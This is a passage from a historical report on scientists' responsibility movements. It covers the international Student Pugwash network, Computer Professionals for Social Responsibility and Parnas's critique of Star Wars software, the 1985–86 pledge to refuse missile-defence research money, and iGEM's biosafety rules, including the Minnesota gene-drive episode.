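### The international network

The international side has lasted better. Students in Canada started a group in 1979, and by 2005 there had been groups in more than 30 countries. Their representatives agreed in 1999 to create a joint organisation, ISYP, which formally began in 2001. Its board could set up a permanent office once it had enough money, but had not done so by 2005.

Sherman Teichman, a retired institute director, began helping to revive ISYP in 2016. The Trebuchet's *Nuclear Concerns & Disarmament* quotes a description of the network as "several hundred early-career individuals". ISYP (2024) reported ten webinars and talks in two years, as well as discussions among young people from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal. More than 100 people attended one online event about ways to work on arms control.

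The network was still active in late 2026. Members spoke at that year's review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and students from several countries organised a first European conference in Pisa in September. New chapters had started in Iran, Nigeria and Spain, according to ISYP.

Most of ISYP's educational work concerns nuclear weapons, a much narrower subject than the American conferences covered. ISYP also has participants produce work of their own. After a 2022 workshop in Berlin, for example, it helped them publish articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Senior Pugwash members still provide contacts and money. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash*, the senior American group received $45,000 in 2025 to help young people attend a conference in Japan.

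### Was neutrality the problem?

Neutrality probably helped Student Pugwash USA attract speakers and money. Supporters of its 1994 conference included the Department of Energy, which is responsible for making US nuclear weapons, the Ploughshares Fund, which works to reduce the danger from them, and the chemical company Ciba-Geigy. It is hard to imagine all three paying for a campaign on weapons or chemicals. Students who had not yet formed an opinion could also attend without joining a cause, which was much harder at a research strike.

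Student Pugwash could not campaign for any particular rule, so it was never likely to leave lasting policies behind. It might still have produced researchers or changed what scientists expected of one another. But many of its activities were discussions, which can end without anyone having to do anything. The students' papers from 1994 were to become a guidebook, with just over 300 copies going to student groups and high school teachers, but no official was waiting for it.

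The Stanford workshops suggest that neutrality was not the main obstacle. Their students also had to investigate a question, but they earned academic credit and often wrote for an agency or legislature that could use the answer. The congressional fellowships went further, offering scientists a year of paid work, again without requiring them to support a cause. Student Pugwash USA could have given its members similar tasks and remained neutral.

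Student Pugwash's staff did recognise that students needed a next step. MacArthur paid for a careers project from 1986, which grew into a programme to connect students with jobs in science and social change. In 1990 the organisation also launched Professional Pugwash for former students. Its management director explained in The Scientist's *Notebook* that senior Pugwash was only for eminent scientists who had been invited to join. A graduate therefore had no obvious route from a campus chapter to the senior conferences. The careers programme might have been another route into safety work, but the organisation does not seem to have published how many people found jobs through it.

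## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, 1981–2013

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was a professional body founded by computer scientists at Stanford University and Xerox PARC, a research centre in nearby Palo Alto. They feared that governments would come to depend on computers for decisions about nuclear war. No student stands out among the known founders, so CPSR is weak evidence of what students can do by themselves. It is relevant here because computing is the field closest to AI, and because one of CPSR's early targets was a military AI programme.

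### A message at Xerox PARC

In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer at PARC, emailed his colleagues about the danger of nuclear war and announced an online discussion group. In his memoir *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein recalls that statements by Secretary of State Alexander Haig had alarmed him and that replies came immediately. Computer scientists from Stanford joined in, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025), and in 1982 the group became CPSR.

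Ornstein was 51 that year and had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In an oral history, Ornstein (2016) said he had left his previous employer because its work was "getting more and more military". Terry Winograd, a Stanford AI researcher who was also involved in the founding, was 35 and an associate professor when the discussion began, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Neither was an early-career researcher. Junior staff could read and answer Ornstein's message, since he sent it to everyone at PARC, but there is little sign that they led what followed.

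The founders' seniority was a practical advantage. Ornstein took early retirement about a year after CPSR began, and he and his wife, Laura Gould, spent the next few years building the organisation and looking for steady funding. The students who led MIT's research stoppage had tried to do similar work while writing their theses.

CPSR started with a narrower purpose than Computer People for Peace, an earlier group that had about 200 members and had disbanded by 1974. According to The Outline, that group joined a lawsuit against police surveillance and helped raise $100,000 in bail for a jailed activist, whom the judge then refused to release. CPSR's founders chose a question on which computer scientists had expertise that most other critics of nuclear weapons lacked.

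### Software that nobody can test in real use

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to develop AI for military use. It planned a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* gives opposition to this programme as the reason CPSR was founded. But Ornstein had sent his message two years before the programme existed, so the fear of nuclear war came first, and the AI programme then gave CPSR something specific to oppose.

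CPSR's members worried especially about "launch on warning", the policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Commanders would have only minutes to decide and would have to rely on computers to interpret the signals. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes that people find only by using them. A bank can fix its program after the first wrong statements go out, but nobody would have tested a nuclear warning system under realistic conditions before the first real attack, and a false alarm could start a war before anyone found the mistake.

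This argument reached a much larger audience after President Reagan asked scientists in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon became known as "Star Wars". It needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads.

### David Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the missile-defence office on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He thought the missile-defence system could never be trustworthy, but he made clear that he did not object to weapons work in general.

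He began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system that continuous mathematics can describe, such as a bridge, a small change in the load causes a small change in the result, so engineers can test some cases and calculate the others. A machine with only a few possible states lacks this property, but engineers can test every state. Neither method works for software, because one wrong character can completely change what a program does, and there are too many states to test them all.

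Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible as the number of conditions in a program grows. A program whose behaviour depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them at a million a second would take around 36 years, and real programs depend on far more conditions. Dividing a program into small modules helps because a programmer can analyse each one, but mistakes can still arise from how the modules interact.

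Ordinary military software has the same problem, and armies use it anyway. Parnas's answer was that they can do so because they test it under realistic conditions and repair it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. Missile defence would allow neither kind of correction, for several reasons:

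- The software would have to recognise targets and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle.
- It would run on a network that the enemy was attacking, so its designers could not predict which parts would still be working.
- Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it.
- The battle might last about an hour, which left no time for repairs.
- It would have to combine more separately changing programs than any earlier project.

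Parnas concluded that even if the builders succeeded, they could never be confident that they had. He also wrote an essay on why AI would not rescue the project. Programmers of the time often built AI systems by collecting rules from human experts and adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed. Parnas thought this made the programs even harder to trust.

### What the programme's defenders answered

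Other members of the panel, who became known as the Eastport group, replied in a report that December. They agreed that one tightly centralised program would be too difficult to build and test, and blamed the designs contractors had proposed. They wanted to give each cluster of weapons and sensors its own software, with only loose coordination between clusters. They argued that engineers could then test a few clusters and infer how the whole system would perform.

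This was a serious answer to the problem of size but a less convincing answer to the problem of surprise, because each cluster would still encounter the enemy's real decoys for the first time during the war. If the clusters shared a mistaken assumption about those decoys, they could all fail together, and tests based on the same assumption would not reveal the mistake.

Some supporters also argued that the programme deserved money even if it never produced a working shield, because it would pay for good research. Parnas devoted his last essay to this claim, replying that military funding of computing research was inefficient and ineffective. Supporters who made this argument also conceded much of his case, since Reagan had promised protection from missiles.

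Parnas's argument shows that nobody could rely on a shield to make nuclear weapons obsolete, but a partial defence might still make an attacker less sure of success. Someone who wanted only that could accept most of what he wrote and still support the programme.

Computer scientists never agreed among themselves about missile defence. In *Speaking as scientists*, the historian Rebecca Slayton compares them with physicists, who treated missile defence as a set of simple systems subject to natural laws and reached some agreement. Computing professionals dealt with complex systems and with how people produce software, and they remained divided between theory and practice. That division would have made it harder for CPSR to speak for the whole profession, however good its argument was.

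Ornstein remembers that the dispute caused rifts between colleagues, some of whom took the plentiful research money. CPSR arranged many of the public debates. Ornstein likes to think that CPSR helped to limit the programme, but he believes cost and repeated experimental failures did far more than its "meager efforts". Since a founder has good reason to claim more credit, his modesty is fairly good evidence that CPSR's effect was small.

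### From nuclear weapons to a "big tent"

By 1990 CPSR was working on much more than weapons. It had a civil liberties project, with $275,000 from a new digital-rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and it advised on workplace computing and the reliability of other systems. It later worked on community networks, which gave local residents access to information and email. In 1993 it published proposals asking that the Clinton administration's planned national information network serve the public interest.

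CPSR's size at this point is uncertain. A notice that Giampapa circulated, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, puts its membership at 3,000 shortly before July 1990. CPSR's own press release about the civil liberties project gives more than 20,000 members in 21 chapters. The smaller figure implies about 140 members per chapter and the larger about 950, so the larger may well be a typing error. CPSR had employed an executive director, Gary Chapman, since 1985 and also had an office in Washington. Stanford's archivists say it had branches in at least 30 countries during the 1990s.

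As CPSR's programme broadened, its idea of what a responsible computer scientist should do changed. Megan Finn and Quinn DuPont trace this change up to 1992 in a 2020 article, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. "Closed world" is the Cold War picture of the globe as a single system that computers could monitor and control, the setting for CPSR's early arguments about nuclear weapons. "Digital utopianism" is the hope that personal computers and networks would make society freer and more equal. As CPSR moved from the first setting to the second, responsibility went from mainly meaning warning people where computers would fail to increasingly meaning helping to build better ones.

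A version of the second idea had appeared years earlier in *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, a 1984 note in the files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The note argues that the profession's responsibility includes finding ways for computers to improve society. It proposes an organisation to promote them, which "we might call" Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. CPSR already had that name, so the note reads like a deliberate challenge. CPSR later moved some way towards this view, though it kept a suspicion of governments and companies that is absent from the note.

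### Conferences, a privacy group and teaching

CPSR's spin-offs outlasted the organisation. The most prominent is the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group founded in 1994. Its first director, Marc Rotenberg, had worked in CPSR's Washington office, so EPIC began with people who already knew the subject and the officials involved.

The Participatory Design Conference began on 31 March 1990, according to the folder list in Online Archive of California's *Records Accession ARCH-2014-081*. Participatory design means involving the people who will use a system, such as office workers or nurses, in designing it. The conference became a regular event and outlived CPSR. It gave researchers a place to present this work and meet others doing it, which is an important condition for a movement's success in Frickel and Gross's theory.

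Another conference, Computers, Freedom and Privacy, brought together groups that seldom cooperated. CPSR, which sponsored it, listed the American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, among the supporting organisations on a flyer. Missile defence would probably not have drawn such a wide alliance.

CPSR's effect on careers is harder to judge. Among its former paid staff, Rotenberg continued to work on privacy, and Chapman taught public policy at the University of Texas, wrote a newspaper column on technology and helped bring free internet access to Austin. But nobody seems to have traced what the ordinary members did later.

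Bowyer (2002) built a course module on safety-critical software around the Star Wars debate, using film of a discussion at MIT that CPSR had sponsored. By then, 17 years after Parnas resigned, most American students no longer knew the substance of the arguments, according to Bowyer. CPSR also left no binding rule comparable to the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA.

### Did the broader mission cause the decline?

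CPSR dissolved in 2013. Its broader mission is unlikely to have been the main cause, although an organisation that campaigns on everything from drones to office software may find it hard to explain why anyone should join. CPSR had already broadened by 1990, and it spread abroad during the following decade and lasted 23 years beyond 1990. Ornstein, writing early in George W. Bush's presidency, described it as "still alive and well".

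Broadening its mission beyond missile defence probably helped the group last longer. Missile defence lost much of its urgency when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and a group devoted only to that subject would have struggled to keep its members or attract grants. A yearly count of members would help confirm this, because new branches abroad could have hidden a decline at home.

The spin-offs may have done more damage. Once EPIC existed, people who cared mainly about privacy could support a specialised group with full-time staff, and CPSR lost people who had made it useful on privacy. According to the dissolution notice, hundreds, perhaps thousands, of organisations were working on issues that CPSR once had largely to itself. This was good for the issues but left CPSR with less to do.

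The notice's explanation is that the age of participatory membership organisations was over. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Union of Concerned Scientists kept a large membership after changing its own focus. But the Union could recruit from the general public, while CPSR depended on computer professionals willing to take part. By the 2000s, those professionals could find a more specialised group for almost any concern that might once have brought them to CPSR.

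## The 1985–86 pledge to refuse missile-defence research money

In May 1985, the month before David Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel, two physicists at Cornell University, graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund and postdoc David Wright, started a campaign against accepting the programme's money. A year later, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to refuse it. The programme still found plenty of researchers, and Congress had several other reasons for the budget cuts that followed. But Gronlund and Wright went on to make their careers in arms control.

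### Why the programme wanted professors

President Reagan addressed his 1983 appeal to "the scientific community who gave us nuclear weapons" (Christian Science Monitor, *Scientific community in uproar on 'star wars' defense*). The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find out whether a national missile defence was possible, began the following year. The administration planned to spend $26 billion on the programme over five years.

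A long-range missile fires its rocket and releases its warheads, which coast through space and then fall back through the atmosphere. SDI's planners wanted to attack at every stage with lasers, particle beams or interceptor rockets, so that each layer of weapons could destroy what the previous one had missed. Suppose an enemy launched 5,000 warheads and each of four layers destroyed 80% of those that reached it. Eight warheads would get through (5,000 × 0.2⁴), which would still be a catastrophe. This result also depends on the layers failing independently. If one kind of decoy defeated two of them completely, 200 warheads would get through.

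According to a staff member's summary in the Forum on Physics and Society newsletter (1986), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in September 1985 that a missile defence could protect some American missiles on the ground. The office also reported that such a defence could not ensure that nearly all Americans would survive if the Soviet Union was determined to destroy their cities.

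SDI had a separate office, under James Ionson, to pay for university research. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist, wrote in the same newsletter that the office invited short proposals in 17 narrow areas. It gave most weight to a project's usefulness to SDI, and it expected research groups to join larger consortia after a brief introductory grant.

Ionson also hoped that professors would help the programme politically. He had told university researchers in March 1985 that their participation would bring "prestige and credibility" and "influence the Congress to be more generous". Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected strongly, saying the university "will not be so used". MIT still let its professors apply for the money. The Cornell campaign reasoned that if applying for a grant counted as political support, publicly refusing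 to apply could count against the programme.

### Two petitions become one

Gronlund and Wright began circulating their petition among Cornell's faculty in mid-June. According to Physics Today, the university soon required anyone applying to SDI to state in writing that Cornell did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. Some campaigners had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. Cornell's vice-president for research, Joseph Ballantyne, told Physics Today he thought they dropped the idea because making research decisions on political and moral grounds would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent.

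Two established physicists, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, started the campaign at the University of Illinois, whereas junior researchers had started it at Cornell. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics faculty members at Illinois had signed their petition. The Cornell and Illinois groups then merged their petitions into a single pledge and circulated it nationally to departments of physical science, computer science and engineering. The Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg were among those who signed it.

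Some campuses adapted the pledge's text. Clark Thompson, then an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, circulated a version that eight computer scientists signed, according to the University of Auckland's *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. His version kept the arguments about feasibility and the arms race but omitted the national pledge's paragraphs about universities.

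### What the signers promised

Signers of the national pledge promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reprints the full text, which gives three groups of reasons:

- A defence reliable enough to protect the population was not technically feasible, and a more limited one would speed up the arms race, endanger arms-control agreements and make nuclear war more likely.
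- SDI money was more likely than other funding to restrict academic freedom and blur the line between open and classified research.
- Scientists who took the money would lend their university's name to the programme and help it win support in Congress, even if they personally opposed it.

The technical and political reasons for the pledge depended on each other. Scientists often accept grants for projects that may fail, so doubts about feasibility did not by themselves justify a boycott. Predictions about Soviet behaviour might have justified one, but physicists had no special authority to make them. Signatories connected the two by arguing that an imperfect shield would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles, and that taking a grant would help the shield's supporters.

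The historian Rebecca Slayton studies this mixture in *Discursive Choices*. She argues that the boycotters chose ways of speaking that helped them challenge military research at universities while keeping their new public identities in line with existing institutions, and that these choices both enabled and constrained them. The pledge's wording shows how that could happen. Because it objected to one badly conceived programme, a physicist who disliked protest could sign it to correct a technical mistake, but it did not address whether universities should take military money at all.

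SDI money could reach signers without their knowledge, even though a grant normally has a named sponsor. In 1988, LeRoy described in Science for the People's magazine how new research centres near universities split military programmes into classified and unclassified parts and passed the unclassified work to professors. A contract could go through so many hands that the researchers didn't recognise the work as military.

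### What the count did and didn't measure

In Washington on 13 May 1986, the organisers announced the 6,500 signatures and reported majorities in 59 physics "research departments". Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* says that the organisers decided what counted as a research department, but it does not give their definition. The figure also means little without the number of research departments in which most people had not signed. Another tally from 1986 grouped senior researchers with the faculty and junior researchers with the graduate students, so its figures for faculty and students include other researchers.

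By October the total was nearly 7,000. The organisers also said that nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. Because this figure combines the departments, many signers in a large one could hide how few signed in a small one. It also covers only physics, though the pledge had gone to engineers and computer scientists too.

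A random survey gives a better idea of what physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, hired a polling company to interview 549 members of the American Physical Society. They opposed SDI by nearly two to one, although 47% approved of Reagan's general performance, so hostility to the president does not explain the result. They opposed deployment by 62% to 23% but testing by only 49% to 43%, and they favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence by 77% to 21%.

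The signers were therefore typical of physicists in disliking the programme but unusual in refusing to do research for it. Kogut and Gronlund had doubted that many physicists would argue publicly for space-based defences, and the group that eventually formed to do so had only about 90 members in spring 1986. But many people who would not argue for the plan were willing to let laboratories study it.

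Scientists at industrial and government laboratories also wrote an open letter asking Congress to slow the growth of SDI, but they did not promise to refuse SDI money. Over 1,600 had signed by June 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. Laboratory staff seldom chose their own funding, and for some of them a pledge would have meant promising to resign.

### Willing researchers were easy to find

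SDI officials said the boycott did not worry them. In August 1985 the SDI office had close to 2,000 applications from academic scientists. "We don't really get excited by two or three universities", Dwight Duston, an SDI official, said in the Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. Even at Cornell, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Simon Worden, an aide to SDI's director, later pointed out that little of the programme's work was basic research and that few people in the wider engineering community had signed the pledge.

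Officials were almost certainly right about the supply of researchers, but the organisers could succeed without causing a shortage. Weissman and Kogut pointed out in a letter to Physics Today that the SDI office kept citing university work and applications as evidence of the programme's value. Thousands of refusals made that claim harder to believe. Kogut told the Christian Science Monitor that he hoped to slow the programme's growth long enough for Congress to reconsider it.

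Worden also argued that even an imperfect defence would deter an attack if it left Soviet planners with no credible military reason to launch one. This argument does not address the pledge's warning that a partial defence would prompt the Soviet Union to build more missiles. Physicists in the random survey agreed by 83% to 11% that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures even to a system that worked against its current weapons.

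### Academic freedom and the cost of signing

Several critics of SDI also criticised the boycott. Roger Newton, a physicist at Indiana University, agreed that the programme was ill conceived and a waste of money, but thought it was wrong to pressure colleagues who wanted to study it. He also called the pledge hypocritical, because many signers worked in fields where they would probably never have sought SDI money.

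Weissman and Kogut replied, in the same exchange of letters, that many signers could have applied. Kogut was looking for money to build a compact supercomputer, and Weissman had consulted for the defence contractor Rockwell on infrared detectors. They conceded that most signers would probably not have received SDI money soon. But they said nearly all the senior signers had risked annoying their funders, and nearly all the junior ones had "drastically limited their options in the job market".

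The risk to junior signers seems real, though "nearly all" may be an exaggeration. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, had told a Senate committee that he was not keen to fund places where someone was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. The official who ran the American Institute of Physics' education surveys noticed more and more new graduates complaining that they could not find work outside defence. A student who had trained in lasers or particle beams gave up much more by signing than a theorist with a permanent post, but their signatures counted equally in the total.

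The academic-freedom objection is harder to answer. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina wrote that he too was deeply concerned about SDI's goals. But he argued that researchers depend on their colleagues to judge their work, and that those colleagues should not also judge which causes are just. His worry applies most strongly to junior researchers. In a department where 53 of 73 professors had signed the pledge, a graduate student who wanted SDI money had good reason to keep quiet about it.

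Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, answered that Ruina had ignored the political pressure behind the funding. Kistiakowsky had argued more specifically that students often choose thesis topics according to which professors can pay them, so a large new fund for weapons research would limit their choices without anyone having to argue with them. The pledge was at least voluntary and left colleagues free to apply for the money. Siekevitz's reply shows that scientists were already under political pressure, but not that the pressure added by the pledge was harmless.

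Another objection was that scientists had decided too early. The physicist Arno Penzias refused to sign a Union of Concerned Scientists statement against SDI because he thought scientists should wait for the evidence. Thomsen points out in his teaching notes that no research programme could be judged in advance if certainty were required. Even so, a later American Physical Society study found that scientists knew too little to judge whether beam weapons could eventually work as part of SDI, according to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. That finding undercut SDI officials' optimism, but it was also more cautious than the pledge, which had flatly called protecting the population infeasible.

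### What happened to the money

SDI's budget kept growing, but much more slowly than the administration wanted. Congress authorised $2.7 billion for 1986, according to a reader's letter in the Christian Science Monitor. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that the administration requested $4.8 billion for 1987 and Congress cut this to $3.5 billion. The budget therefore grew by about 30% instead of the requested 78%. Congress cut the next request as well.

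That is close to what Kogut had hoped for, and the organisers had publicised their count in the year Congress made the first cut. But Scribner gives two reasons for the cuts that had little to do with a boycott. Expert studies had made members of Congress doubt the technology, and many were angry that the administration had reinterpreted the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They had also heard from the laboratory scientists, some of whom knew SDI from working on it. The pledge probably helped show that opposition among scientists was widespread, but no evidence so far connects it to a particular vote.

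The boycott did not reduce physics' dependence on military money. Sweet reported in Physics Today in June 1986 that SDI and the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed the pledge. According to figures LeRoy took from the federal budget office, civilian and military research spending across all fields were each about $17.5 billion in 1980. By 1987, civilian spending had fallen to $14.3 billion and military spending had risen to $31.4 billion. A scientist who refused an SDI grant left the money for another applicant and still had to compete for a shrinking civilian budget.

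A few institutions changed their own rules. Cornell set conditions for applicants, and members of the American Mathematical Society voted that the society would not support SDI and that its representatives would not seek SDI money, according to The Scientist's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. Both measures were narrow. The pledge named a single programme, so it no longer applied once the Defense Department replaced the SDI office in 1993.

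### What the organisers did next

In October 1986 the organisers of the pledge joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in a public education campaign. Gronlund and Wright became senior scientists at the Union in 1992. Wright had worked as a research physicist until 1988, then held a fellowship at Harvard and a post at the Federation of American Scientists, according to the profile *David Wright* on 38 North, a website about North Korea. Gronlund had held research fellowships at MIT and the University of Maryland. She co-directed the Union's global security programme from 2002 to 2020, then moved to an MIT laboratory for nuclear security, according to GovExec, which covers the US government.

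They also kept working on missile defence. Wright co-wrote a 2016 report, published 31 years after the Cornell petition, on what the Union of Concerned Scientists called the "disastrous" American approach.

Since 1990 Wright has been one of the main organisers of the International Summer Symposiums on Science and World Affairs, annual meetings for young scientists who work on arms control. He has also helped train technical specialists in other countries, especially Russia and China. In a 1999 profile, Physics Today described a small but growing group of younger physicists making arms control their life's work, and noted that Gronlund and Wright had a reputation as willing mentors. Unlike the pledge, the meetings gave newcomers a regular place to learn the work and meet people who did it for a living.

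The jobs also mattered, because without them Wright and Gronlund might have had to choose between ordinary physics and unpaid campaigning, as the students who led MIT's stoppage did. Both organisations that employed Wright had come out of earlier scientists' movements, the Federation in 1945 and the Union in 1969.

The couple might have had these careers even without the pledge. According to Physics Today, they were first drawn to arms-control work by its social relevance. But Wright left ordinary physics research only after the campaign, which had brought both of them into contact with their future employer.

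These two careers and the summer meetings long outlasted any effect on SDI's budget that anyone can trace to the pledge. No one knows what became of the other graduate students who signed. The organisers must have kept lists of names by department to work out where they had majorities. If the lists survive, a historian could compare the signers' careers with those of classmates who did not sign.

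## iGEM: safety rules inside a student biology competition

The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition requires its student teams to follow safety rules. Each year, the teams engineer bacteria, yeast or other organisms and present the results at a large gathering. A team that ignores the rules can lose its place, whereas physicists were free to ignore the missile-defence pledge. Regulators, academics and iGEM staff wrote most of the rules, and students have only occasionally changed the institution, so iGEM is mainly an example of an institution shaping students.

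### From a course at MIT to 430 teams

iGEM began in 2003 as a course at MIT in which students designed DNA to make cells blink, according to *Meeting report*, an account of the competition's projects. Its field is synthetic biology, which treats genes as parts that engineers can combine to give organisms new abilities. A team usually plans its project in the spring, works in the laboratory over the summer, and spends the autumn building a website and preparing a presentation. Teams share the genetic parts they make, so later teams can build on them.

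Five teams competed in iGEM in 2004. *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management* (Bao, 2023), a set of slides that iGEM presented to a UN meeting, lists 353 teams in 2019, 249 in 2020 and 397 in 2023, and more than 75,000 alumni. The latest gathering, the Grand Jamboree, took place in Paris from 13 to 16 November 2026. It drew more than 430 teams, according to *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row* (Imtiaz, 2026), and 5,000 students, according to *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners* (Salisbury, 2026). The student count is nearly twice the number of graduate students who signed the missile-defence pledge. Most competitors are undergraduates, though secondary-school and graduate students also take part.

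### Questions, forms and reviewers

iGEM set up a safety committee in 2007. The next year, in iGEM's *Safety* (2008), the organisers asked every team whether its project could endanger researchers, the public or the environment. They also asked whether the team's institution had a biosafety committee, what that committee thought of the project, and whether any of the team's new genetic parts raised safety issues. A team that did not answer could not win a medal.

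Gillum (2019), a member of the safety committee, points out that a competition needs its own rules partly because no international rules cover synthetic biology. National rules vary, and even in the United States the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bind only institutions that take NIH money. Common rules also keep the competition fair between countries.

By 2021 the system had several layers, which iGEM sets out in its *Safety and Security Hub* (2021):

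- A "White List" names the organisms, parts and activities that teams may use freely. A team that wants to use anything else must submit a form and wait for the committee's approval.
- Every team completes a safety form early in the summer and again before the Jamboree, when a supervising academic must sign it. iGEM encourages students to fill in the forms themselves.
- Outside professionals with a certificate in managing biological risks read the forms and look for hazards that the team has missed.
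- Withholding information can lead to immediate disqualification.

iGEM's *Safety/What is Safety* (2016) bans teams from releasing anything outside the laboratory during the competition and from using organisms in the two most dangerous of four risk groups. Secondary-school teams may use only organisms in the safest group.

Teams can also gain from taking safety seriously. Judges consider responsibility when they award medals, and a separate prize goes to the best work on safety or security. The University of Calgary won that prize in 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026). The agency's biosecurity centre has a seat on the safety committee, which reviews forms and writes policies during the year and disciplines teams at the Jamboree when necessary.

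In its original pledge, Student Pugwash asked people to consider the consequences of their work, but nobody checked whether they did. iGEM asks teams to do this for a particular experiment by a deadline, and someone reads their answers. This is much stronger than the pledge, provided the reader can recognise a dangerous project.

Experts disagree about how risky a project is. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 recent iGEM students to rate how likely it was that someone could misuse the research to do serious harm, for up to four real projects from past competitions. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project, and for some projects their ratings covered four of the five possible levels. The experts worked alone, and a committee that discusses its cases might be more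 consistent. Even so, a team's treatment could depend heavily on who reads its form.

### The Minnesota gene drive

An ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing to each of a carrier's offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that raises those odds, ideally to 100%. While carriers are rare, nearly all of them mate with non-carriers, so a perfect drive could roughly double carriers' share of the population each generation. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, but an escaped organism carrying one could alter a wild population across several countries.

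In spring 2016, some undergraduates at the University of Minnesota read a paper on gene drives by the Harvard geneticist George Church. Their leader, Sarah Lucas, said they thought it was "super cool" but immediately saw dangers (Swetlitz, 2016, *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive*). They decided to build a gene drive in yeast and another drive that would reverse it. As a precaution, they used a yeast strain that could hardly survive outside a laboratory and a design meant to stop the complete drive from spreading. They had finished neither drive by October, after months of trouble with contaminated equipment and a fridge that wasn't cold enough.

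The team had completed its safety form, but the professional reviewer did not flag the project. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022) explain in *iGEM and Gene Drives* that the screening looked for known hazards such as pathogens and invasive species, and the students were using yeast. The university's biosafety office had no rule about reporting gene drives and did not know about the project. iGEM's committee had discussed gene drives in September 2015 but assumed it had several years to write a policy. But the students' project came only 11 months after a key paper showed that a gene drive could work in yeast.

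Accounts differ on when iGEM found out. Millett and colleagues write that iGEM did not realise what the team was doing until the students arrived to present their work. But one of those colleagues, Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist who co-chaired the safety committee, told Swetlitz in 2016 that officials already knew from the team's website and saw no immediate danger. Perhaps somebody read the website shortly before the event. Either way, the screening did not identify the project early enough for a reviewer to advise the students before they began.

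People also disagree about what the committee decided in 2015. Oye called the discussion exploratory, while Kevin Esvelt, a gene-drive researcher who attended as an adviser, remembered an agreement to keep gene drives out of iGEM. Nobody told the students about any such agreement.

On 30 October, Oye and others questioned the team in front of hundreds of people. Oye wanted everyone there to understand that a gene drive was "something you don't screw around with". Esvelt did not think the project was dangerous, but said undergraduates should talk to someone like him before trying such work. Kathryn Almquist, a team member, was relieved that they had not completed the drive and thought they might be too inexperienced for the technology.

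Committee members drafted a gene-drive policy during the Jamboree, and iGEM published it in February 2017. Teams may not work on gene drives without special permission. To get it, they must persuade the committee that the project is safe, follow published safeguards, and discuss their plans with gene-drive experts. Three teams in 2017 and another three in 2018 mistakenly reported that their projects involved gene drives, so the committee clarified its definition for 2019.

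By early 2022 nobody had done gene-drive research in the competition since the Minnesota team. Millett and colleagues suggest the extra paperwork and the clear warning may have discouraged people. If so, the policy has worked as a ban, which is probably sensible for undergraduates. But it also means iGEM has never had to supervise an approved gene-drive project, so its elaborate approval procedure is untested.

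The Minnesota students did not set out to change any rules, and the committee would probably have written a policy eventually. Like Janet Mertz's planned experiment in 1971, their project mostly affected when rules were written. Its effect on other teams may have been larger, because in 2016 no country had rules specifically for gene drives that iGEM could have borrowed.

In 2018, after the new policy took effect, a team tried to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches. The team designed a safeguard against the fungus spreading but did not consider whether somebody could misuse the methods. According to Greene and colleagues, iGEM regards this as another near miss and added rules for such projects in 2019.

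### What teams reported and what students knew

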